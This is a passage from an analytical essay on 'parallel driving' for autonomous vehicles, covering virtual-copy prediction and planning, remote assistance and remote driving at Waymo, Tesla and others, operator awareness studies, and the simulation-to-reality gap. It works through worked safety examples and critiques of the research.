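A more serious limitation is that the chain doesn't take the car's own action into account. It forecasts what cars in this situation usually do, whereas the predictive vehicle should forecast what will happen *if* this car brakes or pulls out. The action may also change other people's behaviour. If the car slows down, the van's driver may take that as an invitation to pull out. *Planning by Simulation* (2024) criticises some recent driving methods for overlooking how the car's own plan affects the paths of others, which can lead to unsafe decisions. One repair would be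 to learn a separate table for each action. Near the school, the table for braking would give most of the probability to 20 km/h, and the table for accelerating would give more to 60 km/h.

Another of Liu and colleagues' examples does take the action into account. It uses model predictive control, which simulates several sequences of commands over a short period, applies the start of the best one, and then repeats the calculation. They use it to choose speeds for a group of cars approaching a traffic light, assuming the cars know the distances and the timing of the signal. If a light 300 metres away will turn green in 25 seconds, a car at 50 km/h will arrive about three seconds too early and have to stop. At 43 km/h it can drive straight through. In their simulation the whole group passes the light without stopping. This problem suits prediction unusually well because a traffic light follows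 a timetable, which makes it easier to predict than a child's movements.

### Learning from an artificial world

The virtual vehicles need experience of the results of different actions to choose among them. Parallel learning, the group's general framework for machine learning, supplies this experience by turning "small data" into "big data" and then into "small knowledge". The first step is the rehearsal described earlier, in which a learning program trains on a few real recordings and many artificial variations of them. The program then extracts the knowledge it needs for one specific task, and its actions determine which real data the engineers collect next.

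Li and colleagues illustrate the framework with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. By their account, it started with tens of thousands of games between strong human players and then played more than 30 million against itself. Similarly, a few recordings of cars passing a school could become thousands of virtual passes with different weather, speeds and pedestrians.

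The comparison with Go slightly overstates how well driving can be simulated. The rules of Go are complete and exact, so a simulated game is a real game. No such rules describe how children behave near parked vans. If the simulated children always look before they cross, more practice will only reinforce the car's mistaken prediction that real children do too.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, taking one action and observing one result before it takes the next. In parallel learning, Li and colleagues let one action generate many new data points and collect data on a different schedule from the actions. They also let several learning agents explore different parts of a problem, with a "surrogate agent" that carries out the best action any of them has found. The prescriptive vehicle does much the same job when it chooses among the results of several predictive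 vehicles. *Parallel learning* (2017), an English paper on the framework published six months later, presents parallel learning as a remedy for inefficient exploration, which makes many learning programs need enormous amounts of data.

The 2017 paper on parallel driving combines this framework with deep reinforcement learning and calls the result parallel reinforcement learning. Its central formula gives the value of a state as

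*V*\*(*s*) = min<sub>a</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *μ* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*\*(*s*′) ]

For each action *a*, the program adds the immediate cost *r* to the average cost of the states *s*′ that may follow, then picks the action with the lowest total. The discount factor *μ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Wang and colleagues call *r* a reward, but they minimise it, so it must be a cost. In this formula, unlike in the fuzzy forecast, the probability of the next state depends on the action.

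Suppose that slowing down beside the van carries a penalty of 1 for the delay and that a dangerous encounter with a child carries a penalty of 100. In the artificial world, the chance of such an encounter is 2% if the car keeps its speed and 0.1% if it slows down. With *μ* = 0.9, the penalty for keeping its speed is 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8, while the penalty for slowing down is 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 100 = 1.09, so the car slows down. A small change in the estimated chance of an encounter can reverse this recommendation. If the chance at full speed were 1% instead of 2%, the penalty for keeping speed would be only 0.9, making it the better choice.

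Streets present far too many situations to store a value for each in a table, so Wang and colleagues use neural networks to estimate how good each action is. One variant chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy, and another handles continuous quantities such as steering angles. These are standard reinforcement learning methods. The approach is "parallel" because it combines training data from a real and an artificial system and feeds the results back to both.

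### The prescriptive vehicle

Liu and colleagues describe the prescriptive vehicle as a special kind of predictive vehicle that must be "smarter", because it has to learn how actions are connected to their results over both short and long periods. It learns in two stages. In the first, it looks for the actions that maximise a reward *R*, given the data *X*:

max *R*(*X*, *a*<sub>k</sub>(*X*))

Reinforcement learning can produce a driving policy if somebody has defined the reward. Near a school, for example, the policy might be to slow to 20 km/h whenever a parked vehicle hides the pavement.

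The aim of the second stage is to bring the real car's policy, *P*<sub>R</sub>, close to the artificial policy, *P*<sub>A</sub>:

min *d*<sub>F</sub>(*P*<sub>R</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>)

If the real car would pass the van at 30 km/h and the artificial policy would pass it at 20, this stage should close the gap. It is not entirely clear which policy has to change. Liu and colleagues write that the prescriptive vehicle updates *its own* parameters until the two agree. Taken literally, this means the prescriptive vehicle would learn to pass the van at 30 as well. But the stated purpose is to guide the real car, which requires the real policy to move towards the artificial one.

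If the distance *d*<sub>F</sub> is an average over many situations, a car could match the artificial policy in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and score almost perfectly, even if the one it gets wrong is the child behind the van. A better measure would give more weight to situations where a wrong action does more harm.

The two stages come from Li and colleagues' 2017 work, where the second stage was rather different. The learning program generated new data and measured how well its policy worked on them. In the control of parallel systems, this measure was usually the gap between the system's current and ideal states. The older measure has an advantage for driving, because two cars can brake in different ways and both stop safely before the crossing. Comparing states would count both as successes, but comparing policies would treat the difference as an error.

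This stage is also the least developed part of the scheme. Li and colleagues wrote in 2017 that reinforcement learning already offered strong tools for the first stage, but that much about the second was unknown. Liu and colleagues repeated the point in almost the same terms in 2020. Transferring knowledge from the virtual vehicles to the real one was therefore still largely a research problem when they defined the digital quadruplet.

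### Parallel planning for emergencies

Parallel planning is a more concrete use of the virtual vehicles. In *Parallel Planning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019) designed it for emergencies, when a car may not have time to work out a plan from scratch. The car plans for several possible emergencies in advance, then uses whichever plan fits what happens.

The method starts with artificial traffic scenes, which Hu and colleagues say come from two video games, *Grand Theft Auto V* and *Euro Truck Simulator 2*. A planning network learns to imitate human drivers by training on both real and artificial scenes. It combines a convolutional neural network, which recognises patterns in images, with a memory module that stores information from earlier frames. Reinforcement learning then makes the planner more robust.

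A separate program generates imagined emergencies as short video clips. It combines a variational auto-encoder, which compresses images into short codes and learns to turn such codes back into images, with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a competing network classifies images as real or generated. After training on virtual emergencies, the program generates several clips at once while the car is driving.

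As the car near the school approaches the van, one clip might show a child running out, a second might show the van pulling away, and a third might show its door opening. The planner works out a response to each clip and to the current real scene. If the camera then detects a child's foot beside the van's bumper, the car can immediately use the plan for the first clip. At 50 km/h, responding 0.2 seconds sooner means responding almost 3 metres earlier.

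The method has two weak points. It can only prepare for emergencies that the video program has generated, and it has to match the real scene to the right clip very quickly. A foot beside the bumper might belong to a child about to run or to a delivery driver standing still. If nothing matches, the car still has the plan for the real scene, so it should do no worse than an ordinary car. A wrong match would be more dangerous, because the car would react decisively to something that isn't happening.

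A plan that is ready in time may also be useless because of what the car did earlier. Suppose the child appears 12 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Even with no reaction time, the car needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 19 metres from 50 km/h, so at the higher speed it could not stop in time however well prepared the plan was.

*LookOut* (2021) addresses this problem with contingency planning. It looks for possible futures that would require different reactions from the car, then for a path that leaves a safe reaction open in all of them. Such a planner would slow the car beside the van before anything happened. In simulation, LookOut's plans were safer and less cautious than those of earlier methods. Parallel planning would benefit from the same principle, with the imagined clips influencing the car's current speed as well as its later response.

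Video generation has improved greatly since 2019, which makes the basic idea more attractive. *Sora for hierarchical parallel motion planner*, by Teng, Yan and colleagues, proposes a successor that uses Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to help a planner cope with events unlike those in its training data. Its co-authors include Long Chen and Fei-Yue Wang, who also worked on the original method. It is a perspective article that argues for a direction of research. Experiments in *Drive&Gen* (2025) found that generated video helps driving models cope with conditions outside those they were built for. That supports training with artificial scenes, but a car that generates such scenes and acts on them while driving needs much more from them.

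Objects in the clips have to behave like physical objects. If a parked van disappears halfway through a clip, a planner may well choose to drive through the space it occupied, so keeping the van in the scene matters much more than realistic lighting. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) generates video of traffic as simple overhead maps instead of lifelike street scenes, and extracts the vehicles' paths from it. It also measures "hallucinations", such as vehicles that vanish or split in two.

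### Two ways back to the car

The artificial world can send commands back to the real car in two ways. The prescriptive vehicle can send guidance for the car's own planning and control software to use, or tele-control can operate the car more directly from outside. Liu and colleagues assign the use of tele-control to a cloud management system. Han and colleagues had already combined the two in 2018, when they wrote that parallel vehicles would gain safety from "remote control, guidance and planning".

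Each test car carried a laser scanner, two cameras, a wireless link, an emergency stop and an industrial computer that handled perception, planning and control. The car near the school could therefore receive guidance such as "pass the van at 20 km/h" and work out the braking itself. This design is practical, but it makes the real vehicle much more complex than the 2017 principle suggested.

Tele-control could involve a person or only software. At Changshu, a human operator could take over on request in an emergency, which SAE International would class as remote driving. If the cloud system steered the car with no person involved, that would be neither remote driving, which requires a human, nor guidance that the car can reject. Liu and colleagues do not say which of these cases their cloud management system covers, or whether guidance or tele-control takes precedence when the two conflict.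 They report that a 2018 public demonstration included "responsive takeover" in general traffic and "active takeover" in emergencies. The names suggest that an operator could sometimes step in without waiting for a request.

Before a command leaves by either path, something should check that it is safe. The prescriptive vehicle has this job, but its formulas contain no safety constraint. The second stage does include a condition:

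*g*<sub>P</sub>(|*a*′ − *P*<sub>R</sub>(*F*<sub>A</sub>(*a*′))|) ≤ 0

This condition is another round trip. It starts with an action, predicts the resulting state with the artificial state function *F*<sub>A</sub>, and checks that the real policy maps that state back to roughly the same action. It doesn't include the distance to a pedestrian, the edge of the road or the grip of the tyres, so a policy could satisfy it perfectly and still run over the child.

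Safety might instead be part of the reward, which Liu and colleagues leave undefined. But a reward allows trade-offs. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a dangerous encounter was acceptable because slowing down would have lowered the reward more. A separate constraint capping that chance at 0.5% would have ruled out keeping the speed, however much time it saved. A constraint seems the better design for a car near a school.

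Liu and colleagues suggest learning methods that account for safety, behaviour and the situation, but they also do not say how good a result must be before a command is released. A usable test might require the predicted risk to be below a limit and the virtual copy to have matched the real car closely over the last few seconds. The command would also need an expiry time, because an instruction such as "Pass the van at 20 km/h" is useless once the car has passed the van.

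Even a simple limit on risk is hard to check while the car is moving. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision is below one in a million, ordinary simulation needs about three million runs without a collision. Importance sampling would reduce the number, but most of the work would still have to be done before the trip. The artificial world could approve types of manoeuvre at that stage, then use live data only to check that the current situation fits an approved type.

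If the test fails, the system should withhold the command and either leave the car to its own software or call a person. The trials relied on a person for emergencies, but Liu and colleagues do not say what triggers a request for takeover. Without a defined trigger, the operator may get the call only when the child is already in the road.

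## The case for a person at the other end, as adviser or as driver

Waymo does not rely on its remote staff to prevent crashes, so they should never get a call as late as that. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, described this arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven American companies how people support their driverless vehicles. The car's software does all the braking and swerving, and it requests guidance from staff in ambiguous situations. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Amazon's Zoox told Markey that they work in much the same way. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort.

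### One Waymo request from start to finish

When the car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of cones, it sends a request for help, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without an answer. Waymo's system routes the request to an available assistant who has passed the test for that type of request. Requests range in complexity from checking whether the car is clean or occupied to providing a path around an obstacle.

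The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras beside the three-dimensional scene, and Waymo also lets assistants rewind the video. Rewinding helps because the assistant has not been watching the car. In live video, a lorry that stopped five seconds ago and will probably move again soon looks the same as one that has been unloading for five minutes and may not.

Meanwhile the car keeps working on the problem. McNamara writes that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. When a reply arrives, on average within seconds of the request, the software compares it with the current scene and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of his examples, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin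 the road, and it does so. The assistant then returns to the pool, and their next request will probably come from a different car.

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Roughly half of its assistants work in the United States, including the whole Event Response Team, the senior staff who deal with collisions, police officers and tow trucks.

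When Waymo reported having 70 assistants on duty, it had 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars and 34 rides an hour for each assistant. The ratio may have changed since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles by late November.

These numbers don't show that the cars rarely need help. If an answer took 30 seconds, an assistant working without a pause could give 120 an hour, or more than three for every ride. The real rate is probably much lower, but only the companies know it. All seven refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often people intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional came closest to answering, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This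 suggests that its software has become better at getting round obstacles, though a smaller share of requests doesn't necessarily mean fewer requests.

### What the car can check, and what it can't

The case for advice depends on the car making a final check before it acts. If a cyclist appears after the assistant has drawn a path, the car's own sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits, so the only harm from a delayed picture is a few lost seconds. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on advice based on stale video or sound if that advice conflicted with reality. The same check catches some human mistakes. For example, the software should refuse to follow a path that an assistant has drawn through a parked car.

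Security is another argument for having the remote person advise rather than drive. Interiano points out that Aurora's trucks have no channel that lets anyone outside steer, brake or accelerate them. An intruder who broke into the assistance system could therefore only make suggestions.

The argument is good for physical obstacles, but the check is much weaker for questions of meaning, such as which lane the cones close or whether a police officer's wave applies to this car. The car asked because it could not work out the answer, so it is poorly equipped to detect a wrong one. Markey's office cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

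Waymo tries to make wrong answers rare. Its assistants have to requalify every six months, and anyone who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spent several days at one of the centres, and confirmed that the work followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance. The audit also looked at whether the assistants were advising or driving. This is useful evidence about procedures, but it doesn't show how often their answers are wrong.

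Another weakness is that the car has to detect that it needs help. Rivers reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and in three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Assistants can easily tell a car that a lane is closed, but nothing prompts the car to request help if it wrongly classifies the lane as open. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

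Here the artificial world has an advantage over an adviser who waits for questions. A virtual vehicle could compare the car's route with a current list of roadworks and send a warning without being asked. But someone would have to keep the list up to date, and a much simpler program could make the same comparison.

### Between advice and driving

Several kinds of help fall between a one-word answer and a hand on a remote steering wheel.

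| What the person sends | What the car's software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | Chooses a path and drives it | A Waymo assistant confirms which lane is closed |
| Approval | Proposes a plan, then carries it out if it is safe | A Motional car stops in a confusing pick-up area and suggests a way through |
| A lane or a path | Checks the path, then steers and sets the speed | A Motional assistant suggests two lane changes to get past a blockage |
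| A nudge | Makes one short, slow movement | A Waymo specialist moves a stopped car onto the shoulder |
| Steering and speed | Limits what the person can do | A Tesla operator drives at up to 10 mph |

Drawing a path is the most interesting of these because it divides the work sensibly. The person decides where the car should go, and the car decides when and how fast. A path also stays useful for longer than a steering command, because a line drawn round a parked lorry remains correct until something moves, while the right steering angle changes within a second. May Mobility's software can reject a suggested route, adjust it or put it off until conditions allow. Motional adds the plans its staff have reviewed to its training data, so similar requests may later become unnecessary.

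Waymo insists most strongly on advice alone, but even it saw a need for something stronger. Its 2 mph nudge is for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road. Only the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move, and it then drives with its steering at fixed angles until it is completely on the shoulder. The nudge had not been used outside training when McNamara wrote his letter, and it has much less use for now because Waymo has "temporarily restricted freeway operations", according to a spokesperson quoted in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

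### Why a person might have to drive

A suggested path is useless if the software rejects every path or if the fault is in the software itself. The car then stays where it is until somebody arrives. Waymo sends a roadside crew to retrieve it, and Motional sends field staff. That may be fine on a quiet street, but a car stuck across a tram line or outside a fire station can do harm.

Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, defended remote driving to Markey, saying it lets the company promptly move a vehicle from a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

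This would take fewer staff than it may seem. Suppose that one ride in 50 needed two minutes of remote driving, which is surely an overestimate. At Waymo's volume in February, that would keep fewer than two people busy on average. The company would need more than two on duty, because a storm or a power cut can strand many cars at once, but it would not need a driver for every car.

Other businesses routinely use remote driving to move cars. Vay, a Berlin company, launched a commercial service in Las Vegas in January 2024. A remote driver brings an empty rental car to the customer, who then drives it. After the trip, a remote driver takes the car away. The car doesn't need to be able to drive itself, so it is much simpler than a robotaxi. In this one respect, remote driving fulfils Wang's wish for a simple vehicle better than parallel driving has. But the remote driver has to do everything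 a robotaxi's software does, at ordinary traffic speeds, with no automated driving system to catch mistakes.

### The remote driver's station

Remote driving is a loop in which every stage adds some delay. Cameras on the car record a picture, a computer compresses it, and a wireless link carries it to the driver's screen. The driver looks, decides, and moves a wheel, pedal or joystick. The command travels back, the car responds, and the next picture shows the result.

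The remote driver also can't feel the car lean or brake, and may not hear what is around it. Ordinary video makes distances hard to judge. Designers try to compensate with extra cameras, on-screen lines that show where the current steering angle will take the car, and views built from other sensors.

Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested such views on a real, car-sized electric vehicle, whereas many earlier studies used simulators or small robots. The vehicle had a 360-degree lidar and three cameras, each covering about 84 degrees at 15 frames a second. The 18 participants sat in the same car park as the vehicle and used a single 24-inch screen and a radio controller. Most were students, and 13 had little or no experience of remote operation.

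They drove around a course about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide, with a parking space, a tight turn, an obstacle and a stop line. Everyone completed three laps, each with a different view:

- video from the three cameras
- a view from above and behind the vehicle, made up only of lidar points
- front-facing video together with a lidar view from directly above

The researchers varied the order of the views and had half the participants drive the course in the opposite direction, so that practice would not favour one view.

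The combined view did best. Participants rated its usability at 77.9 out of 100, and their workload score was 34.6 out of 100, significantly lower than with lidar alone. They also finished the course faster, although that difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.046). Boker and Lanir had earlier found that a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to spot, but their 150 participants looked at the views without driving. Quite possibly, both results are right, and a view from above helps people judge a gap but not recognise what is in it.

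Software builds the overhead view from sensor data, so the view resembles a very simple artificial world. It gives some reason to think that a virtual copy could help a remote driver as well as a planning program. However, the test was easy because nothing on the course moved, the link was fast, and participants could practise for as long as they liked.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, with remote operators there and in Palo Alto. Tesla's software assigns an operator when a car or passenger requests help, and operators can't connect to cars at will. The operator can talk to the passenger, change the destination, restart a system, or move the car a short way forwards or backwards.

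The operator may drive the car as a last resort. Steakley writes that the operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, although elsewhere in her letter she says it must be stationary. The car's automated driving system must grant access, and it checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. It also limits the speed to 10 mph.

The difference between Waymo's 2 mph and Tesla's 10 mph is proportionally larger in stopping distance than in speed. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 8 centimetres to stop from 2 mph and 2 metres to stop from 10 mph, not counting reaction time. Many of the places where a car gets stuck have less than 2 metres of clearance.

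*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports five crashes with a remote operator at the controls among Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports to the federal road safety regulator. The first was in Austin in July 2025, when an operator turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Another followed in Austin in January 2026, and in May a car hit a tree stump in Houston. In August, an operator tried to edge forward a car that had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV in Dallas, and touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. The same month, an operator hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph.

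Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but such reports would be unlikely to include takeovers that went well. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla hasn't published the total.

The details of the crashes are more informative than the count. The fence, the stump, the SUV and the dumpster were all stationary, and at least three of the crashes happened at 8 mph or less. We would expect this if operators find it hard to judge distances on a screen, but it isn't proof, because remote drivers get the tightest gaps, which the software couldn't handle. An experienced driver in the seat might have scraped the SUV too. A speed limit reduces the damage from such crashes but doesn't help the driver see the gap.

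### Workload and regained awareness

A remote driver needs what psychologists call situational awareness, which means noticing what is around the car, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Drivers may lose it if they stop paying attention after an hour of watching an uneventful screen. They may also lack it when they have just connected to an unfamiliar car, because even a fully alert driver may not know that a child ran behind a van ten seconds earlier.

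In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 participants from Cranfield University in England monitor a simulated car or drone on three large screens. After about ten uneventful seconds, up to three nearby vehicles or drones converged on it at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away, arriving in a little over three seconds. Participants then reported the hazards they noticed and rated their awareness and workload. They did this with the screens alone, with only a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, and with both.

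The vest improved awareness without adding to the workload, even when the screens were off. Watching the drone was harder than watching the car, since hazards could come from above and below as well.

This is a promising result for a cheap device, but the awareness scores are the participants' own ratings, and the researchers cite evidence that such ratings reflect confidence more than knowledge. The test also took place in a simulation, where the position of every hazard is known exactly. In a real control room, the vest could only pass on hazards that the car's sensors had already detected, which are the ones the car needs the least help with.

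Participants in this experiment never took control, while those in Kuczma and colleagues' test had it from the start. Most research on takeover concerns drivers sitting in the car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers take over from the automation in nine scenarios that combine three traffic densities with three distracting tasks. The analysis separates awareness of the road from spare mental capacity. The distinction also matters for remote operators, because a rewind button can restore their awareness but gives them one more thing to do.

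The most helpful experiment for settling the argument would connect people without warning to a car they had not been watching and measure how long they needed before they could drive it safely. Until there are good results from such experiments, it is sensible to begin from a standstill or close to it, as Tesla does, so that the operator has time to look around.

A whole working day is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Kuczma and colleagues' sessions lasted about 45 minutes and the Cranfield sessions no more than two hours, whereas Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's operators spend about seven and a half hours a day in the seat. The companies may have good reasons for these differences, since a shift with few requests is less tiring than a busy one, although long quiet periods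 also make operators lose attention.

### The takeover station in parallel driving

Parallel driving also has a remote driver, the operator who could take over in an emergency at Changshu. Liu and colleagues pointed a Kinect at this operator, an inexpensive depth-sensing camera that Microsoft first sold for video games. It tracks the eyes, mouth, head and upper-body joints, and the system can detect when the operator is busy with something else, such as a text message.

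Liu and colleagues' system watches the operator with a camera and warns a distracted operator to concentrate until the car requests a takeover or the driving task is over. The operator therefore has to stay attentive before anything has gone wrong. Waymo's assistants don't have to do this between requests. The Changshu operator is more likely to know what has just happened on the road, but has to stay alert through long periods with nothing to do, which people are bad at.

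Such a camera cannot detect whether someone looking straight at the screen has understood the scene. Researchers can test this in simulators by freezing the picture and asking what is in it, but nobody could do that during a real emergency. Liu and colleagues show the monitoring system at work but report no measurements of how quickly or how well operators took over.

Their own virtual vehicles might help the operator. When the request arrives, the descriptive vehicle could replay the last ten seconds from above, and the predictive vehicle could mark the van that a child may step out from behind. The operator would then start with some of the awareness a driver in the car would have. Liu and colleagues do not propose this, and it would only be as good as the virtual copy. Still, it seems a more natural use of the artificial world than having software and a person compete over who should guide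 the car.

The takeover station is only one part of Liu and colleagues' framework, and by their definition a remote-driving station with no virtual vehicles behind it would not be parallel driving. People could still easily come to use the name for the station alone, since a person at a wheel is easier to demonstrate than a set of virtual vehicles. It is unclear whether Chinese companies have done this. McNamara writes that some American and Chinese companies use remote teleoperation, but he does not mention what the Chinese ones call it.

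## Whether the virtual copy is accurate enough to guide a car

Guidance from the artificial world can help only if the simulated street resembles the real one. The copy has to match the car's movement, the objects around it and the behaviour of other people.

The driverless car approaches a parked van near a school at 30 km/h. If the virtual car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within 7 metres. On a wet road where the real car manages only 3 metres per second squared, it needs almost 12. Small errors also grow with time. A speed that is wrong by 1 km/h puts the virtual car 80 centimetres out of place after three seconds. A heading that is wrong by 2 degrees puts it 70 centimetres to one side after 20 metres, which could be most of the gap beside the van.

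The copy can correct errors like these fairly easily, because the car's motion follows known physics and the car reports its speed and position many times a second. The van sends no data, so the copy depends on sensors to locate it. People are even harder to predict. If the copy predicts that a child will walk at 1.5 metres per second and the child runs at 3, the predicted position is 3 metres out after two seconds. The copy could also get the event itself wrong, by predicting that the child will wait at the kerb when the child runs into the road.

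How accurate the copy must be depends on the advice. "Slow to 20 km/h beside the van" is still good advice if the copy has misplaced the van by a metre, but "pass the van with 60 centimetres to spare" is not. A copy could therefore be accurate enough for cautious, general guidance well before it can be used to steer the car.

### The Changshu experiments

The public demonstration of parallel driving took place on the last day of the 2018 IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, a research conference held that year in Changshu. Liu and colleagues list its four parts:

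- a "central driver" detected the vehicles' status in real time
- responsive takeover in general traffic
- active obstacle avoidance
- active takeover in an emergency

Monitoring and takeover need a good connection and a remote operator, and ordinary on-board software can avoid obstacles. So the demonstration might have looked the same to a spectator if the virtual vehicles had been switched off.

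Liu and colleagues' experiments in Changshu involve the virtual vehicles more directly. People drove several real vehicles while lidar and radar recorded the roads and traffic. The researchers used these recordings to build artificial scenes in PanoSim, a driving simulator, and the virtual vehicles learned from the human driving. The situations included intersections, a tunnel, overtaking, U-turns and giving way to pedestrians. The researchers could then add vehicles and pedestrians to create emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage on a real road.

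The paper shows a lidar map next to its PanoSim version, and a real camera picture next to the virtual driver's view. The pairs look reasonably alike, but a virtual scene can look right even if the kerb is half a metre out of place.

The closest thing to a test of accuracy is a pair of plots comparing the speed and steering angle of real and virtual vehicles. The curves clearly differ. The virtual speed sometimes drops to zero, and the virtual drive takes longer. Liu and colleagues explain that they added emergencies to the virtual drive, so the virtual vehicle stopped to avoid collisions that the real one never faced. That is a good explanation, but it means the two drives took place under different conditions, so the plots cannot show how accurate the copy is.

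A proper test would give the real and virtual cars the same commands on the same road and measure how far apart their positions were after one, three and five seconds. Liu and colleagues report no such measurement. They also give no baseline, such as the same cars on the same route without virtual vehicles, or with a simple rule to slow down beside parked vans. They don't count the incidents that guidance prevented or caused. Both counts matter, because a system that causes more collisions than it prevents is worse than no system.

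The trials show that engineers can connect real cars, a simulator and a takeover desk, and that a virtual car stops for virtual hazards. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the results demonstrate the framework's effectiveness seems too strong. Both papers on the digital quadruplet also end by stating that the framework still needs significant research and development.

### How well the models recognise what a driver is doing

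The descriptive vehicle is also supposed to copy the driver, and Liu and colleagues give numbers for this part. Their software takes colour pictures of a driver, separates the person from the background, and uses a neural network to sort the pictures into seven kinds of behaviour, including normal driving, checking a mirror, texting, answering a phone and using the radio.

The network classifies 83.1% of 5,544 cases correctly. Its accuracy is only 39.8% on class 4 (449 of 1,127 cases), compared with about 94% on the other six classes together. It labels most of the class 4 cases it misses as class 5 or class 1, but it never labels a case from another class as class 4.

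Liu and colleagues do not say which behaviour the number 4 stands for. If it is checking a mirror, the mistake may be fairly harmless, but if it is texting, the virtual driver could be watching the road while the real one looks at a phone. The group wanted to use such results to generate virtual drivers who behave like real people, and the error would carry over to those drivers.

The network that predicts lane changes does better, at 96% half a second ahead, but it needs a camera on the driver. A car can film its own driver but not the driver of a lorry in the next lane. Half a second is also short. A car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, and sending the warning takes up part of it.

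Even a network with 96% accuracy can give mostly false alarms when lane changes are rare. If a driver changes lane once every 50 seconds, only one in every 100 half-second intervals contains a lane change. Over 10,000 intervals, a network that is right 96% of the time whether or not a lane change is coming would catch 96 of the 100 lane changes and raise 396 false alarms, so about four out of five warnings would be wrong.

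Newer networks surely predict better than one from 2018, but human behaviour remains the hardest thing to copy. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, write that drivers' behaviour is so uncertain and nonlinear that it is still hard to model, even with large sets of recorded behaviour. Their testbed at Tsinghua University in Beijing uses real people instead. Volunteers at driving simulators control virtual cars or small physical ones on a 1:14-scale table-top road network, and a cloud server puts all of them into the same traffic. This is a sensible way to test driving software, but it doesn't help a live copy of a real street, which has to predict drivers who aren't using simulators.

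### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers call the difference between a simulated road and a real one the reality gap. Hu and colleagues trace it to differences in lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users. Dong and colleagues add that simulators do not accurately reproduce the uncertainty of sensor measurements or the delays in communication and computing.

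Several methods aim to produce driving software that works despite the gap. Domain randomisation varies simulated conditions such as grip and light so widely that the real road should fall within the range. Transfer learning trains the software in simulation and then adapts it to real data. Robust reinforcement learning trains the software against an opponent designed to make it fail.

These methods help a car that carries the finished software on board much more than they help a live copy. Randomised training can prepare a car for surfaces from dry asphalt to ice, but a copy that predicts where this car will stop has to determine which surface the car is on now. Measurements from the car show little about tyre grip until it brakes or turns hard, so the copy may not have enough data to identify the surface until too late.

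Digital twins and parallel systems use data from the real car to correct the virtual model. Similarly, in parallel testing, engineers use results from a real test track to improve a virtual one, which they also use to find more demanding tests for the real track.

The field has no common way to measure the gap, so it is hard to judge how much any of this narrows it. Hu and colleagues list the lack of a common measure among the main unsolved problems, along with the tendency of methods built for one situation to work badly in others.

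Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025) at Clemson University show how much detail a good virtual copy of a car needs. In *Digital Twins in the Cloud*, they model the suspension, engine, gearbox, steering, air resistance and how each tyre slips. They set the braking model from the car's stopping distance at 60 mph. They ran 256 test cases on computing clusters, with many simulations in parallel, and estimate that the method shortens the path from development to deployment by a factor of about 30.

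They still call the fidelity of simulation a key concern. Their twin's task is also much easier than a guardian angel's, because its results go to engineers, who can repeat or discard a strange one. A car cannot do this with a strange recommendation it receives 20 metres from the van.

### Continuing a drive after a person takes over

A test platform at Tongji University in Shanghai comes closer to using a virtual copy to judge a real drive. The platform, described in *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025), combines real and simulated traffic on a closed test site. The site has 14 automated cars, mannequins, roadside sensors and remote-controlled vehicles with soft foam bodies, which a car under test can hit without much harm.

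A safety driver who takes over from the software during a road test may prevent a crash, but then nobody can tell whether the software would have coped. One function of Cui and colleagues' system addresses this common problem by continuing the drive in the digital twin. At the moment of takeover, the system sends the scene to a traffic simulator, which moves the surrounding vehicles while the driving software keeps driving the virtual car.

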